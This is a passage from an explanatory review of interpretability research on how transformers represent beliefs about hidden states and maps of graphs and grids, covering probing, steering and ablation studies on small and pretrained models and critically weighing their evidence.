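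In Mess3, the odds of the next token are a linear function of the belief, so a network that stored only those odds could show much the same picture as one that stored the belief. A second process, RRXOR, distinguishes these two possibilities. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Once an observer knows where each group of three starts, the odds of the second bit are even whatever the first bit was. But the first bit helps determine the third, so a good predictor has to remember it.

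RRXOR has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. No single layer contained the full arrangement, so Shai and colleagues had to join the hidden states from all the layers to recover it. The last layer can discard information that doesn't affect the next token.

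These results are correlational. Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network performs Bayesian updates, and they didn't edit its beliefs. They also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require a linear representation, and we know that training produces one only from experiments.

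### How attention builds the pattern

Bayes' rule computes each belief in a sequence from the previous one, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once. Each of its attention heads adds up contributions from the earlier tokens, and a token's contribution can't depend on the belief computed from the tokens before it.

In the two-room example, the first reading of A raises the probability by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.80. Each chance to change rooms multiplies this shift by 0.8, so one step later it is 0.24. After a second reading of A, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.92. Adding the shifts from the two readings would instead give 0.50 + 0.24 + 0.30 = 1.04, which is too large to be a probability.

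In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found this kind of addition in one-layer transformers trained on variants of Mess3. The vectors that attention copies from the three tokens point towards the three corners of a triangle. The attention to a token n steps back is roughly proportional to (1 − 3x)^n, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. With x = 0.15, the factors for tokens one, two and three steps back are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The weighted sums form a fractal that is visibly different from the fractal of true beliefs, and the MLP then stretches and compresses it into nearly the right shape. The fractals before and after the MLP both appear in plots made with principal component analysis, which doesn't use the true beliefs, so the arrangement is not an artefact of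 a regression.

The theory also predicts when a network with one attention head will fail. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, and a token's influence should switch between positive and negative with each step back. One head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head learned an incomplete version of the triangle and made worse predictions, and a second head fixed this by supplying the negative contributions. Piotrowski and colleagues mostly compare their equations with learned weights, but here they changed the architecture and got the result they had predicted.

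### Beliefs that anyone could decode

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a small transformer with 2.68 million parameters closely matched optimal predictions for a hidden Markov model. On sequences no longer than those in training, the uncertainty of its predictions differed from the exact value by 0.000075 bits on average. Its outputs alone don't reveal how it does this, and a successful probe may not either.

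In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four states and six symbols. The states changed in the same way in every process, but the symbols revealed them clearly, moderately or hardly at all. The table shows how well a linear probe recovered the exact beliefs. The three error columns give the divergence between decoded and true beliefs, so lower is better.

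| Symbols | R², trained | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four tokens | Effect of swapping states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 | 0.227 |
| Moderate | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 | 0.072 |
| Noisy | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

An R² above 0.9 doesn't by itself show that a network has learned to represent the belief, because an untrained network does about as well and a plain list of the last four tokens does better. The belief depends mostly on recent tokens and, as with Othello-GPT, random weights don't erase those. Shai and colleagues can partly answer this objection, since their fit improved during training.

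The last column comes from an intervention in which X replaced a hidden state with one from another sequence. It shows how much more the output changed when the two hidden states represented different states of the process than when they represented the same one. The difference was substantial with clear symbols and almost vanished with noisy ones. Part of the decline comes from the task itself, because noisy symbols depend so little on the state that even a perfect predictor would show a small difference.

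*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) makes a stronger causal case. Its networks have 4,051 parameters and read groups of three tokens in random order. One token shows the value of a cause, and the other two are effects, each of which matches the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. At 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 for the matching cause, and two effects that agree give 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

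For one context, the networks never learned from examples in which the cause came after both effects. They still predicted the cause in such examples far better than a random baseline, though with about ten times their overall error. Editing the internal belief shifted the outputs as Bayes' rule predicts. So in networks of this size, researchers can find a belief that affects the output and carries over to cases missing from training.

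### Several unknowns at once

Representing a belief takes many dimensions if the environment has many parts. Suppose an agent is unsure which of nine cells it is in and whether a door is open. There are 18 combinations, so a belief about all of them needs 17 dimensions. If the two uncertainties are independent, the agent can store separate beliefs in nine dimensions, eight for the cell and one for the door.

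In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network learns one joint belief about several hidden processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five processes in parallel and encoded each combination of outputs as one of 432 tokens, so the individual tokens didn't reveal that they had five parts. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in 10 in total. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the network's activations fell to about 10, and the network represented the five beliefs at right angles to each other.

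The larger networks had room for the joint version and still gave similar results. When the processes were not fully independent, separate beliefs lost some accuracy, but the networks still learned them first and added dimensions only later. This suggests that in an agent, position, key and door might each have their own directions, even where a joint code would predict slightly better.

### The grid walkers

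The clearest study of where a latent map comes from uses a grid. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on the moves of a walker that starts at (0, 0) and takes 20 steps: left, right, up or down. The network reads up to eight moves and predicts each next one. It never receives coordinates. There are three variants:

- The looper must return to its starting point.
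- The double-endpoint walker must finish at (−4, 0) or (4, 0), chosen at random.
- The obstacled walker must return to the start without entering (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) or (3, 0).

All paths that obey the rules are equally likely, given the endpoint. In each variant, the position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict the whole future as well as anyone can. The next-step odds are different, though, even for two walkers at the same place and time. The study's formulas give the following odds after four moves to the right:

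| Next move | Looper | Double-endpoint walker |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 39.1% | 25.6% |
| Right | 14.1% | 24.6% |
| Up | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| Down | 23.4% | 24.9% |

The looper has 16 steps left and must return, so it tends to move left. The other walker is already at one of its two endpoints. That endpoint is about 50 times as likely as the other to be its target, and the walker has no strong tendency to move in either direction.

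#### A shared map, then separate odds

After the attention step of the first layer, the hidden states of all three variants carry the same three quantities,

[x/t, y/t, log t],

where (x, y) is the position and t the number of moves so far. An ordinary probe can recover them, but the researchers also ran the regression the other way and predicted the hidden states from the three quantities. This worked with an R² of 0.86 to 0.99. The three numbers are therefore nearly all that these vectors contain, although each vector has at least 32 components.

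The attention head gives about equal weight to every move so far. The vectors it copies for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so their average is the walker's net displacement divided by t. After right, right, up and left, for example, the average is (0.25, 0.25). Each copied vector also has a part that depends only on the move's place in the sequence, and averaging these parts gives a code for time that closely follows log t.

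An untrained head with roughly even attention would also average the moves, so a probe might find the position in its output too. The reverse regression is more informative because it shows which variation the learned vectors encode. The shares of the four kinds of move can vary in three independent ways, and the vectors encode only the two that affect position.

Linear CKA measures how similarly two networks arrange the same states, and equals 1 if the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. After attention, the score between well-trained networks for different variants was 0.95 to 0.97, as high as between networks trained on the same variant. The arrangements diverged after the MLP. For instance, the score between the looper and a one-layer network for the obstacled walker fell from 0.82 to 0.43. By the end, each network's hidden states were arranged according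 to its variant's next-step odds.

The obstacles provide a test like the one with RRXOR. At (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), the walker can only go up or down, with the same odds at each position. A network that encoded only the odds of the next step could merge the three positions, but their representations stayed separate after attention.

Still, one cell of the grid can correspond to several points on the shared map, depending on how many moves the walker has made. A walker at (2, 0) has the coordinates (1, 0) after two moves and (0.5, 0) after four. The map also leaves out walls, which change the odds that later layers compute but not the coordinates after attention. A search for the hole that a wall should leave in the latent space could therefore give different results at different layers of the same network.

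#### Equal predictions without the map

The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read the moves one at a time and update a single running vector, the hidden state. Except for the smallest networks on the walker with obstacles, they predicted about as well as the transformers. Probes recovered the position and the next-step odds from their hidden states. But the three map quantities explained only 48% to 79% of the variance in those states, and no stage contained the map without much else mixed in. For the two variants without obstacles, the networks' similarity to the transformers was about 0.5 to 0.7.

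So the world alone doesn't determine the shape of a latent space. These networks all faced the same grid, but what they had to predict shaped the later layers of the transformers, and the architecture determined whether there was a separate map at all. Attention can easily compute averages, and position is an average of moves.

The study has no interventions, so it doesn't show directly that the later layers rely on the map. It is also an easy case in one respect, because the moves always determine the position. The only uncertainty is about the double-endpoint walker's target.

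### Pretrained models

Nobody knows the hidden states of the process that produces English text, so researchers can't compute what a large language model should believe about them when it reads ordinary prose. Instead, they have put a known process into the prompt or the training text, or searched a trained model for simplexes without knowing what the corners should represent.

#### Hidden Markov data in the prompt

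In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), Dai, Gao and colleagues gave pretrained models long sequences from hidden Markov models and no other information. The models' predictions approached the optimum as the sequences grew longer. In the 28-layer Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe on 243 principal components recovered the belief almost perfectly from the second layer onwards. With three states, the decoded beliefs formed a noisy version of the expected fractal.

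The researchers then tested whether the model uses this information. They ran it on one sequence and patched in the hidden state from another, either in full, only along its main components, or with the smallest edit that changed the probe's output to the other belief. All three methods steered the predictions when applied in later layers. In the first three layers they failed when the states changed slowly and the observations were noisy, although the probe was already accurate there. A likely reason is that later layers can attend to the earlier tokens again and undo the edit. The belief was also decodable in OLMo-2-1B, which predicts these sequences less well, but even replacing the whole hidden state had no effect.

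The belief may not be the best description of what Qwen computes. Dai and colleagues got the strongest effects by editing a different quantity, the prediction of a rule that uses only the last few tokens and learns its weights from the sequence so far. This isn't very surprising, because that quantity is a score for each possible next token and so is already close to the output. But the model's behaviour also supports this account, since its predictions under noisy observations came to match those of such a rule by the 64th token. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate Bayesian inference over a limited window rather than carrying it out exactly. The decodable fractal would then be partly a by-product, much like the beliefs that X decoded from four tokens.

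#### Curved beliefs about numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predicted probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The hidden states traced one smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and another as the spread varied. These curves are representation manifolds of the kind Modell and colleagues described.

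After the model has read hundreds of numbers, little doubt remains about the mean, so a "belief" on the curve is closer to an estimate than to a set of probabilities. Uncertainty shows more clearly when the source changes. In one test, the mean changed from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions soon shifted to match, but their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. In the latent space, the path from the old belief to the new one passed through a region of high uncertainty.

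In a causal test, the researchers steered the model in the usual way, along the straight line between the average hidden states for 300 and 700. Going halfway moved the mean of the predictions to about 500 but made them much too spread out. For comparison, an even mixture of the two original distributions would have a standard deviation of about 224 instead of 100. Moving the hidden states along the curve kept the spread closer to the right value. In this model, the curvature therefore matters when editing a belief, even though linear probes can read the mean well at every layer.

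#### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to natural language. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its hidden states along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active one had a 0.05 probability of changing to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on this text alone.

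An ideal observer with full access to Gemma could identify the active direction 76.2% of the time. A linear probe on the new transformer identified it 57.7% of the time and recovered the observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. Most of this doesn't depend on knowing that the directions form a ring, because a control network trained on text where the direction could jump to any other reached an R² of 0.41. The two networks did equally well on text before the first change of direction, where knowing about the ring can't help, so the overall gap of 0.08 is the best evidence that the first network had learned how the active direction changes.

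Jerpelea also asked whether the eight states themselves form a ring, which is a separate question from the shape of the beliefs. Using only text before the first change, the average hidden states for the eight directions showed no circle in their main components. Averages that included later text did lie in a circle, in the right order, but this was partly an artifact of the averaging. Shortly after a change, the hidden state still carries traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, so averaging pulls neighbours together whatever the network has learned.

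A fainter ring remained. Jerpelea found a plane in which the correct circular order explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the controls, the correct order didn't stand out. If the eight averages had been equally far apart, any order would have explained 2/7 (29%) of the variance, so the ring is a modest part of the arrangement. The study is correlational, since Jerpelea didn't edit the beliefs or the ring. The trap could affect any study that averages hidden states over a walk between neighbouring states.

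#### Searching without a known answer

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B with no planted process. Levinson grouped sparse autoencoder features that lie in a common low-dimensional space, then fitted a simplex to each group's activity on web text, which produced 13 candidates. A simplex could also arise because different features respond to different kinds of text, without representing a mixture of possibilities. Levinson therefore checked whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the next-token odds better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one of two tests, and none of three random groupings did.

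Interventions were less convincing. Levinson pushed the model towards a corner and had another model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. The best candidate, which seems to separate third-, first- and second-person text, scored 0.419. The random groupings scored between 0.150 and 0.358, about the same as most real candidates. Even for the best candidate, the judge could hardly recognise the text at one of the three corners, and the candidate lost its predictive advantage in the middle of the simplex, where a mixture should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

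### Poker and hidden cards

Poker is a natural setting for studying beliefs because players act without seeing each other's cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style network on over two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and a non-linear probe reached about 98%. To study uncertainty, they trained a non-linear probe to predict equity, the estimated chance of winning, with every other player's private cards masked. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the true values, so they accounted for about a third of the variance.

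Kamel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network has beliefs about the hidden state of the game, but the evidence is only correlational, and the network may simply be summarizing the visible cards. A player's own cards and the shared cards are both in the text, and they largely determine the equity. The signal was also strongest in the earliest layers, which would fit this simpler explanation. One could isolate beliefs about the opponents by comparing hands with the same visible cards but different betting, and testing whether the decoded equity falls when an opponent's bets suggest a strong hand. Probes for opponents' hidden information in strategic games, as in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), and for the beliefs of a grid-world agent also raise the question of whether the model acts on the decoded information.

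## Graphs that a model builds from its prompt

An agent on an unfamiliar website has to work out the site's layout from the pages it has seen so far, which are recorded in its prompt. It can't rely on having learned the layout in training, because the site may not have existed then. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a pretrained language model reads a walk through a hidden graph while its weights stay fixed.

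### Tracing a hidden grid

In *ICLR*, short for "in-context learning of representations", Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words at random on a four-by-four grid. A walker starts on one word and keeps moving to a random neighbour, which gives a text such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The text contains no description of the grid. The model predicts the next word, and its score is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours. A model that spread the probability evenly over all 16 words would score about 0.20.

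Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages with principal component analysis. The plot showed no grid when the prompt was short, but with a long prompt the 16 points in layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B (which has 32 layers) formed a recognisable grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. A ring of 10 words and a honeycomb of 30 also appeared, and four other Llama and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters gave similar results. The effect was stronger in deeper layers. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other in layer 26, in line with their positions on the ring.

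The Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours lie close together, fell as the prompt grew. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues conclude from this order that the model first reorganises its hidden states and can then predict valid moves. The timing would also fit a single process that affects the hidden states early and the predictions later.

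They also suggest that the model in effect minimises this energy. They prove that if points minimise it without collapsing onto each other, their first two principal components are the two smoothest non-constant patterns over the graph. The measured components matched these patterns with cosine similarities of about 0.95 for the grid and 0.94 for the ring, but only 0.75 for the honeycomb. The theory may also explain why the plotted grid is wider in the middle than at the edges, which they attribute to the walker visiting the middle more often. In the smoothest patterns on a four-by-four grid, the columns are at about −0.92, −0.38, 0.38 and 0.92, so the middle gap would be some 40% wider than the outer ones even if every word appeared equally often.

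New structure can coexist with old structure. When Park and colleagues put the seven weekdays on a ring in scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the calendar's circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first and switched to the new ring as the prompt grew. After that switch, the components with the most variance did not match the model's behaviour.

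In a small causal test, Park and colleagues took the hidden state of the last word and changed only its first two principal components to match those of another word in the graph. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases on the grid and 61% on the ring, compared with 16% and 17% after edits with a random vector. Changing three components raised the figures to 68% and 77%. So the plane in the plot has some influence on the next word, though they say it doesn't fully explain the predictions.

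### Remembering which word came next

A model could predict valid moves without a map. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the prompt, the model could predict "bird" when "apple" appears again. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) argues that Llama-3.1-8B solves the task this way.

An induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention head. Suppose the prompt contains "apple bird" and, much later, "apple" again.

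1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds information about "apple" to the residual stream. The hidden state at "bird" now records that "apple" came before it.
2. At the second "apple", an induction head searches for earlier positions with that record. It finds "bird" and raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

If the prompt also contains "apple house", the circuit can split the probability between "bird" and "house". Every word it retrieves is a valid move, because consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours.

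To find the heads, the researchers gave the model random sequences repeated twice and ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended in each of these two ways. They then set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero during the grid task.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy after a long prompt | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
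| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Without the top induction heads, the model kept the grid but lost most of its accuracy, so the grid is not enough for good predictions. It is harder to establish whether the grid is necessary. Switching off the previous-token heads damaged both the grid and the predictions, but those heads also record which token came before each one. The induction heads use these records, so losing them would have hurt the predictions even if the grid had survived. A cleaner test would remove the grid and leave the records intact.

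Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. Their baseline assumes that a model predicts perfectly for any word that has already occurred. If all n words are equally likely, the chance of this after l tokens is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

Neither this curve nor a stricter one that requires two occurrences matched the model's accuracy, which rose slowly and then quickly. But this mismatch only rules out perfect copying. Real induction heads may need many examples before they outweigh the model's other predictions about what follows "apple", and on honeycomb graphs the model generally did worse than the baselines.

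The causal test with the principal components is also inconclusive. Changing those components partly turns the representation of "apple" into that of another word, and an induction head uses the representation of the current word to find its earlier occurrences. The edit could therefore change the predictions even if the model never uses the distances between words.

### How mixing neighbours draws the map

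Even if the model only needs a record of word pairs, that doesn't explain why the grid appears. ICLR Blogposts attributes it to the previous-token heads. Each time "apple" occurs, these heads add information about the preceding word to its hidden state, and that word is always one of its neighbours in the grid. Averaged over many occurrences, the hidden state for "apple" becomes a mixture of "apple" and all the words around it. The averaged hidden states of two adjacent words therefore share components, because each contains part of the other word.

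The effect is easy to calculate for a ring of four words. Let a, b, c and d be unit vectors at right angles to each other, in that order around the ring. The squared distance between any two of them is 2, so they contain no trace of the ring. Now add half of each neighbour:

- a′ = a + ½(b + d)
- b′ = b + ½(a + c)
- c′ = c + ½(b + d)
- d′ = d + ½(a + c)

For neighbours, a′ − b′ = ½(a − b − c + d), which has a squared length of 4 × ¼ = 1. For opposite words, a′ − c′ = a − c because they share the same neighbours, so the squared length is still 2. The four points therefore form a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of √2. The normalised Dirichlet energy falls from 0.67 to 0.50, although no step in the calculation searches for a map or minimises any quantity.

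The original four vectors form the raised ring described earlier, with corners half a unit above and below the plane. Every corner's neighbours are at the opposite height, so adding them to the corner cancels the height and leaves the flat square.

The researchers applied the same step to 16 random vectors with 4,096 components each, using the average of each word's neighbours. A plot of the original vectors showed a shapeless cloud, and one round of mixing turned it into a clear four-by-four grid. If the starting vectors are exactly perpendicular unit vectors, the average squared distance after mixing is 1.33 between neighbours and 2.60 between all other pairs.

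Llama's individual hidden states fit this account. When "math" followed "plane", its hidden state tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math", and when it followed "egg", between those for "egg" and "math". A similar problem arose in Jerpelea's study of planted variables, where averaging over a walk pulled neighbouring states together whatever the network had learned. Here the mixing happens inside the model, so it isn't purely an artefact of the analysis, but the averages still look more like a map than any single hidden state does.

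This explanation has two gaps. An actual attention head can't add an exact copy of the previous word's vector, because it first passes that vector through a matrix that discards most of its dimensions. The bigger problem is that previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. The simple model doesn't explain this delay, though repeated mixing across layers and positions might.

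### Transitions the model never read

An induction circuit that only copies exact word pairs would fail on a pair absent from the prompt. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*.

Their first test used 36 words on a six-by-six grid. After a random walk of up to 1,024 tokens, the model clearly favoured neighbours over other words on new five-word test routes. It did almost equally well when the same route had already occurred once near the start. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't rely only on copying. The argument is weak because the word pairs in the new routes generally weren't new. The grid has 120 possible moves, so a 1,024-token walk contains each one eight or nine times on average, and one more occurrence would hardly help an induction circuit.

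The second, much better test used a hidden four-by-four grid in which each cell had four related words, such as four animals or four kinds of food. At each step, the walker moved to a neighbouring cell and the model read one of that cell's four words, chosen at random. The prompt omitted some word pairs. For example, the walk might go from "dog" to "bread" and from "cat" to "rice", but never from "cat" to "bread". When one of these missing transitions was inserted after about 2,000 tokens, the model still favoured words from neighbouring cells, far more clearly than it did early in the prompt.

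This rules out a mechanism that can only repeat exact pairs, but it doesn't establish that the model has a map of the grid, because other pairs of their words in the prompt showed that the two cells were connected. An induction head that treats "cat" and "dog" as similar could retrieve what followed "dog" and apply it to "cat". The researchers made this easier by choosing words whose similarity the model had already learned in training. Their score also adds up all the words in neighbouring cells, so it may partly reflect pairs that appeared in the prompt. A harder test would use unrelated words in each cell, or withhold every transition between two cells and check whether the model can infer the connection from the rest of the grid.

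Hosseini and colleagues also found that the path from one hidden state to the next became straighter as the prompt grew. They measured the angle between successive steps in layers 15 to 25, and across five prompt lengths, the straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores of valid neighbours. A random walk often turns and doubles back, and an accurate map would preserve those turns, so a straighter path is not a better map. In tasks such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, the answers showed no such straightening. The study includes no interventions, so the straightening may be a sign of confident prediction rather than a cause of it.

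### Steering along the curved map

Moving a model's hidden state along the map can show more directly whether the map's shape matters. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, first developed their method on familiar sequences such as weekdays. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the hidden states for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's hidden state with a series of points between two answers' averages, either along the curve or along a straight line.

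Steering along the curve moved the most likely answer through the days in order, while steering along the straight line often made it jump from the first day to the last. In some tasks, straight steering also made unrelated words more likely than any sensible answer. Across four kinds of sequence, curved steering kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer than straight steering did to those the model produces without edits. This agrees with the results of Sarfati and colleagues for beliefs about the mean of a list of numbers.

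Following the curve partly guarantees this result, since the curve passes through the average hidden state for every day in between. Wurgaft and colleagues ran the more informative reverse test, starting with a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searching for hidden states that would produce it. For weekdays, the path they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line, although the search was not constrained to follow the curve.

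They then applied the method to two graphs in the prompt, a five-by-five grid and a nine-by-nine cylinder (a grid with one pair of opposite edges joined). The grid's hidden states lay on a surface shaped roughly like half a sphere. Moving along one direction of this surface shifted the model's predictions up or down the grid with almost no change in column, and moving along the other shifted them across the grid with almost no change in row. Steering in a straight line again made the predictions jump.

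The two directions, and therefore the grid of hidden states, affect the model's prediction of the next word in this task. The experiment is also evidence against a flat map, on which a straight line between two cells in a row would pass through the cells between them. But it doesn't rule out the induction account. The researchers replaced the hidden state at the last token, which must contain whatever information the model uses to predict the next word. If that hidden state resembles the usual one at "milk", later layers will predict the neighbours of "milk", regardless of how the model computed them.

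The study's correlations are less impressive than they look. Distances along the fitted surface in the latent space correlated at 0.99 with distances along a similar surface fitted to the outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight lines through the grid's latent space. But both surfaces connect the cells in their grid order, so on either one, a route across four cells would tend to be longer than a route across one even if every cell had its own unrelated direction.

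### Using the map for a new task

Copying works only for predicting the next step of a walk. An agent would also need a map for other tasks, such as finding a route between two places it has never visited consecutively. Lepori and colleagues tested a simpler task in the experiments that introduced the term "inert representation". After the walk, the prompt illustrated a rule, such as "move two cells down", with pairs of words. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word.

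The tests used three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, with walks long enough for the hidden states to resemble the grid. Accuracy was poor in almost every test. The best results, about 40%, were on the four-by-four grid with rules that moved one or two cells.

Even 40% may overstate how much the models used the grid. For the one-cell rule, a model could name any word that had appeared next to the given one and be right 33% of the time. For the two-cell rule, the grid has only eight valid pairs, and the prompt contained six of them. No word recurs, so those pairs and the question use 13 of the 16 words. A model that ruled out those words could guess among the other three and also be right a third of the time.

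The models could learn the rule itself. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead of a walk, some of them got more than 75% right on the same grid. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in turning the walk into a usable layout. The words' hidden states also resembled the grid less in the examples than in the walk, which suggests that the models didn't carry the layout over to the part of the prompt where they needed it.

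Even on the original task, the models often failed when the walk was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the last word and the answer. They reliably continued the same walk when it was at the start of their own reply. The hidden states resembled the graph equally well in both cases, if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. The models may have failed because they rely on an induction circuit, which predicts from the current token, and that token was no longer a word in the walk.

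Models that reason in text before answering can also use the layout by writing it down. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, did fairly well when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no errors when the prompt described the grid explicitly. It could also usually identify the grid and its size from the walk, which is easier than working out where each word belongs.

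### Examples from other worlds

Matsutani and colleagues improved on these results by showing the model how to do the whole task. Each demonstration contained a walk, examples of the two-cell rule and a correct answer. The words were in new positions each time, and no demonstration revealed their positions in the final question. Lepori and colleagues had tried three demonstrations that all used the same arrangement of words, with little success. Matsutani and colleagues used up to 32, and accuracy rose for all three Qwen3 base models on all five types of graph. Demonstrations with other types of graph also helped.

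They checked whether the demonstrations improved the map by fitting a probe that projects hidden states onto a plane and calls two words neighbours if they land close together:

p(neighbours) = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²).

Here z_u and z_v are the projected points, β is a fitted threshold and σ turns the result into a probability. The probe's score is how often it ranked a pair of neighbours above a pair of non-neighbours. In layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, it did so 78% of the time without demonstrations and 76% with 16 of them, where guessing would give 50%. The map was mediocre even without demonstrations, because the walks had at most 80 words, and adding demonstrations didn't improve it.

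A flat plane doesn't suit every graph. One of the five was a four-by-four torus. Because its edges are joined, each row is a ring, which takes two numbers, and so is each column. The probe for this graph therefore used four dimensions, with the ideal position

(cos 90°i, sin 90°i, cos 90°j, sin 90°j)

for column i and row j. Neighbours have a squared distance of 2, while all other pairs are at least 4 apart, so a single threshold separates them perfectly. (A doughnut shape in three dimensions would keep the connections but distort the distances, because its inner rim is shorter than its outer one.) Searching for this map with a two-dimensional plot would make a good representation look broken.

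#### The map moves

The map's location in the latent space did change. Matsutani and colleagues compared the planes that probes found with different numbers of demonstrations, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical planes and 0 for planes at right angles. In the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the overlap was 0.19 between 0 and 16 demonstrations and 0.88 between 16 and 32, so the location changed much less over the second 16 demonstrations. The words kept roughly the same positions relative to each other throughout.

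The paper also reports that the average hidden state shifted in a direction nearly perpendicular to the map. This is weak evidence by itself, because almost any direction in a 2,560-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a given plane. The change in overlap is better evidence, as is the finding that probes fitted without demonstrations did worse on hidden states from prompts that had them.

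The demonstrations plausibly move the map to a place where later layers can read it. With 16 demonstrations, the token before the answer also attended relatively more to the walk than to the examples of the rule. The representations of the words in those examples became more grid-like, a structure that Lepori and colleagues had found missing.

#### Erasing the map

To test whether the model uses the map more after demonstrations, the researchers erased it. For every word in the final walk, at every layer, they applied

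h ← h − Π(h − h̄),

where h̄ is the average over all words and Π keeps only the part that lies in the probe's plane. All the words then have the same position in that plane. They fitted a new probe to what remained and repeated the process, for 20 rounds in all. As a control, they removed equally large parts of the hidden states in random directions. The table shows how much each kind of erasure reduced the log-probability of the correct answer.

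| Model and graph | Map erased, no demonstrations | Random, no demonstrations | Map erased, 16 demonstrations | Random, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4×4 grid | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4×4 grid | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B, 4×4 grid | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-4B, torus | 0.213 | 0.512 | 0.220 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-8B, torus | 0.188 | 0.264 | 0.168 | 0.135 |
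| Qwen3-14B, torus | 0.096 | 0.226 | 0.167 | 0.135 |

Erasing the map did more harm, relative to the random control, with demonstrations than without them. This was true in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on the map, though still only partly.

Their full results support a more cautious conclusion. The harm from erasing the map grew in only 8 of the 15 combinations, while random damage, the control, became less harmful in all 15 once the model had seen demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, erasing the map was worse than random damage in 9 of the 15. The effects are also small, since a reduction of 0.106 lowers the probability of the right answer by only about a tenth. This may be partly because the erasure was incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe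 in layer 20 of Qwen3-4B still ranked pairs correctly 68% of the time.

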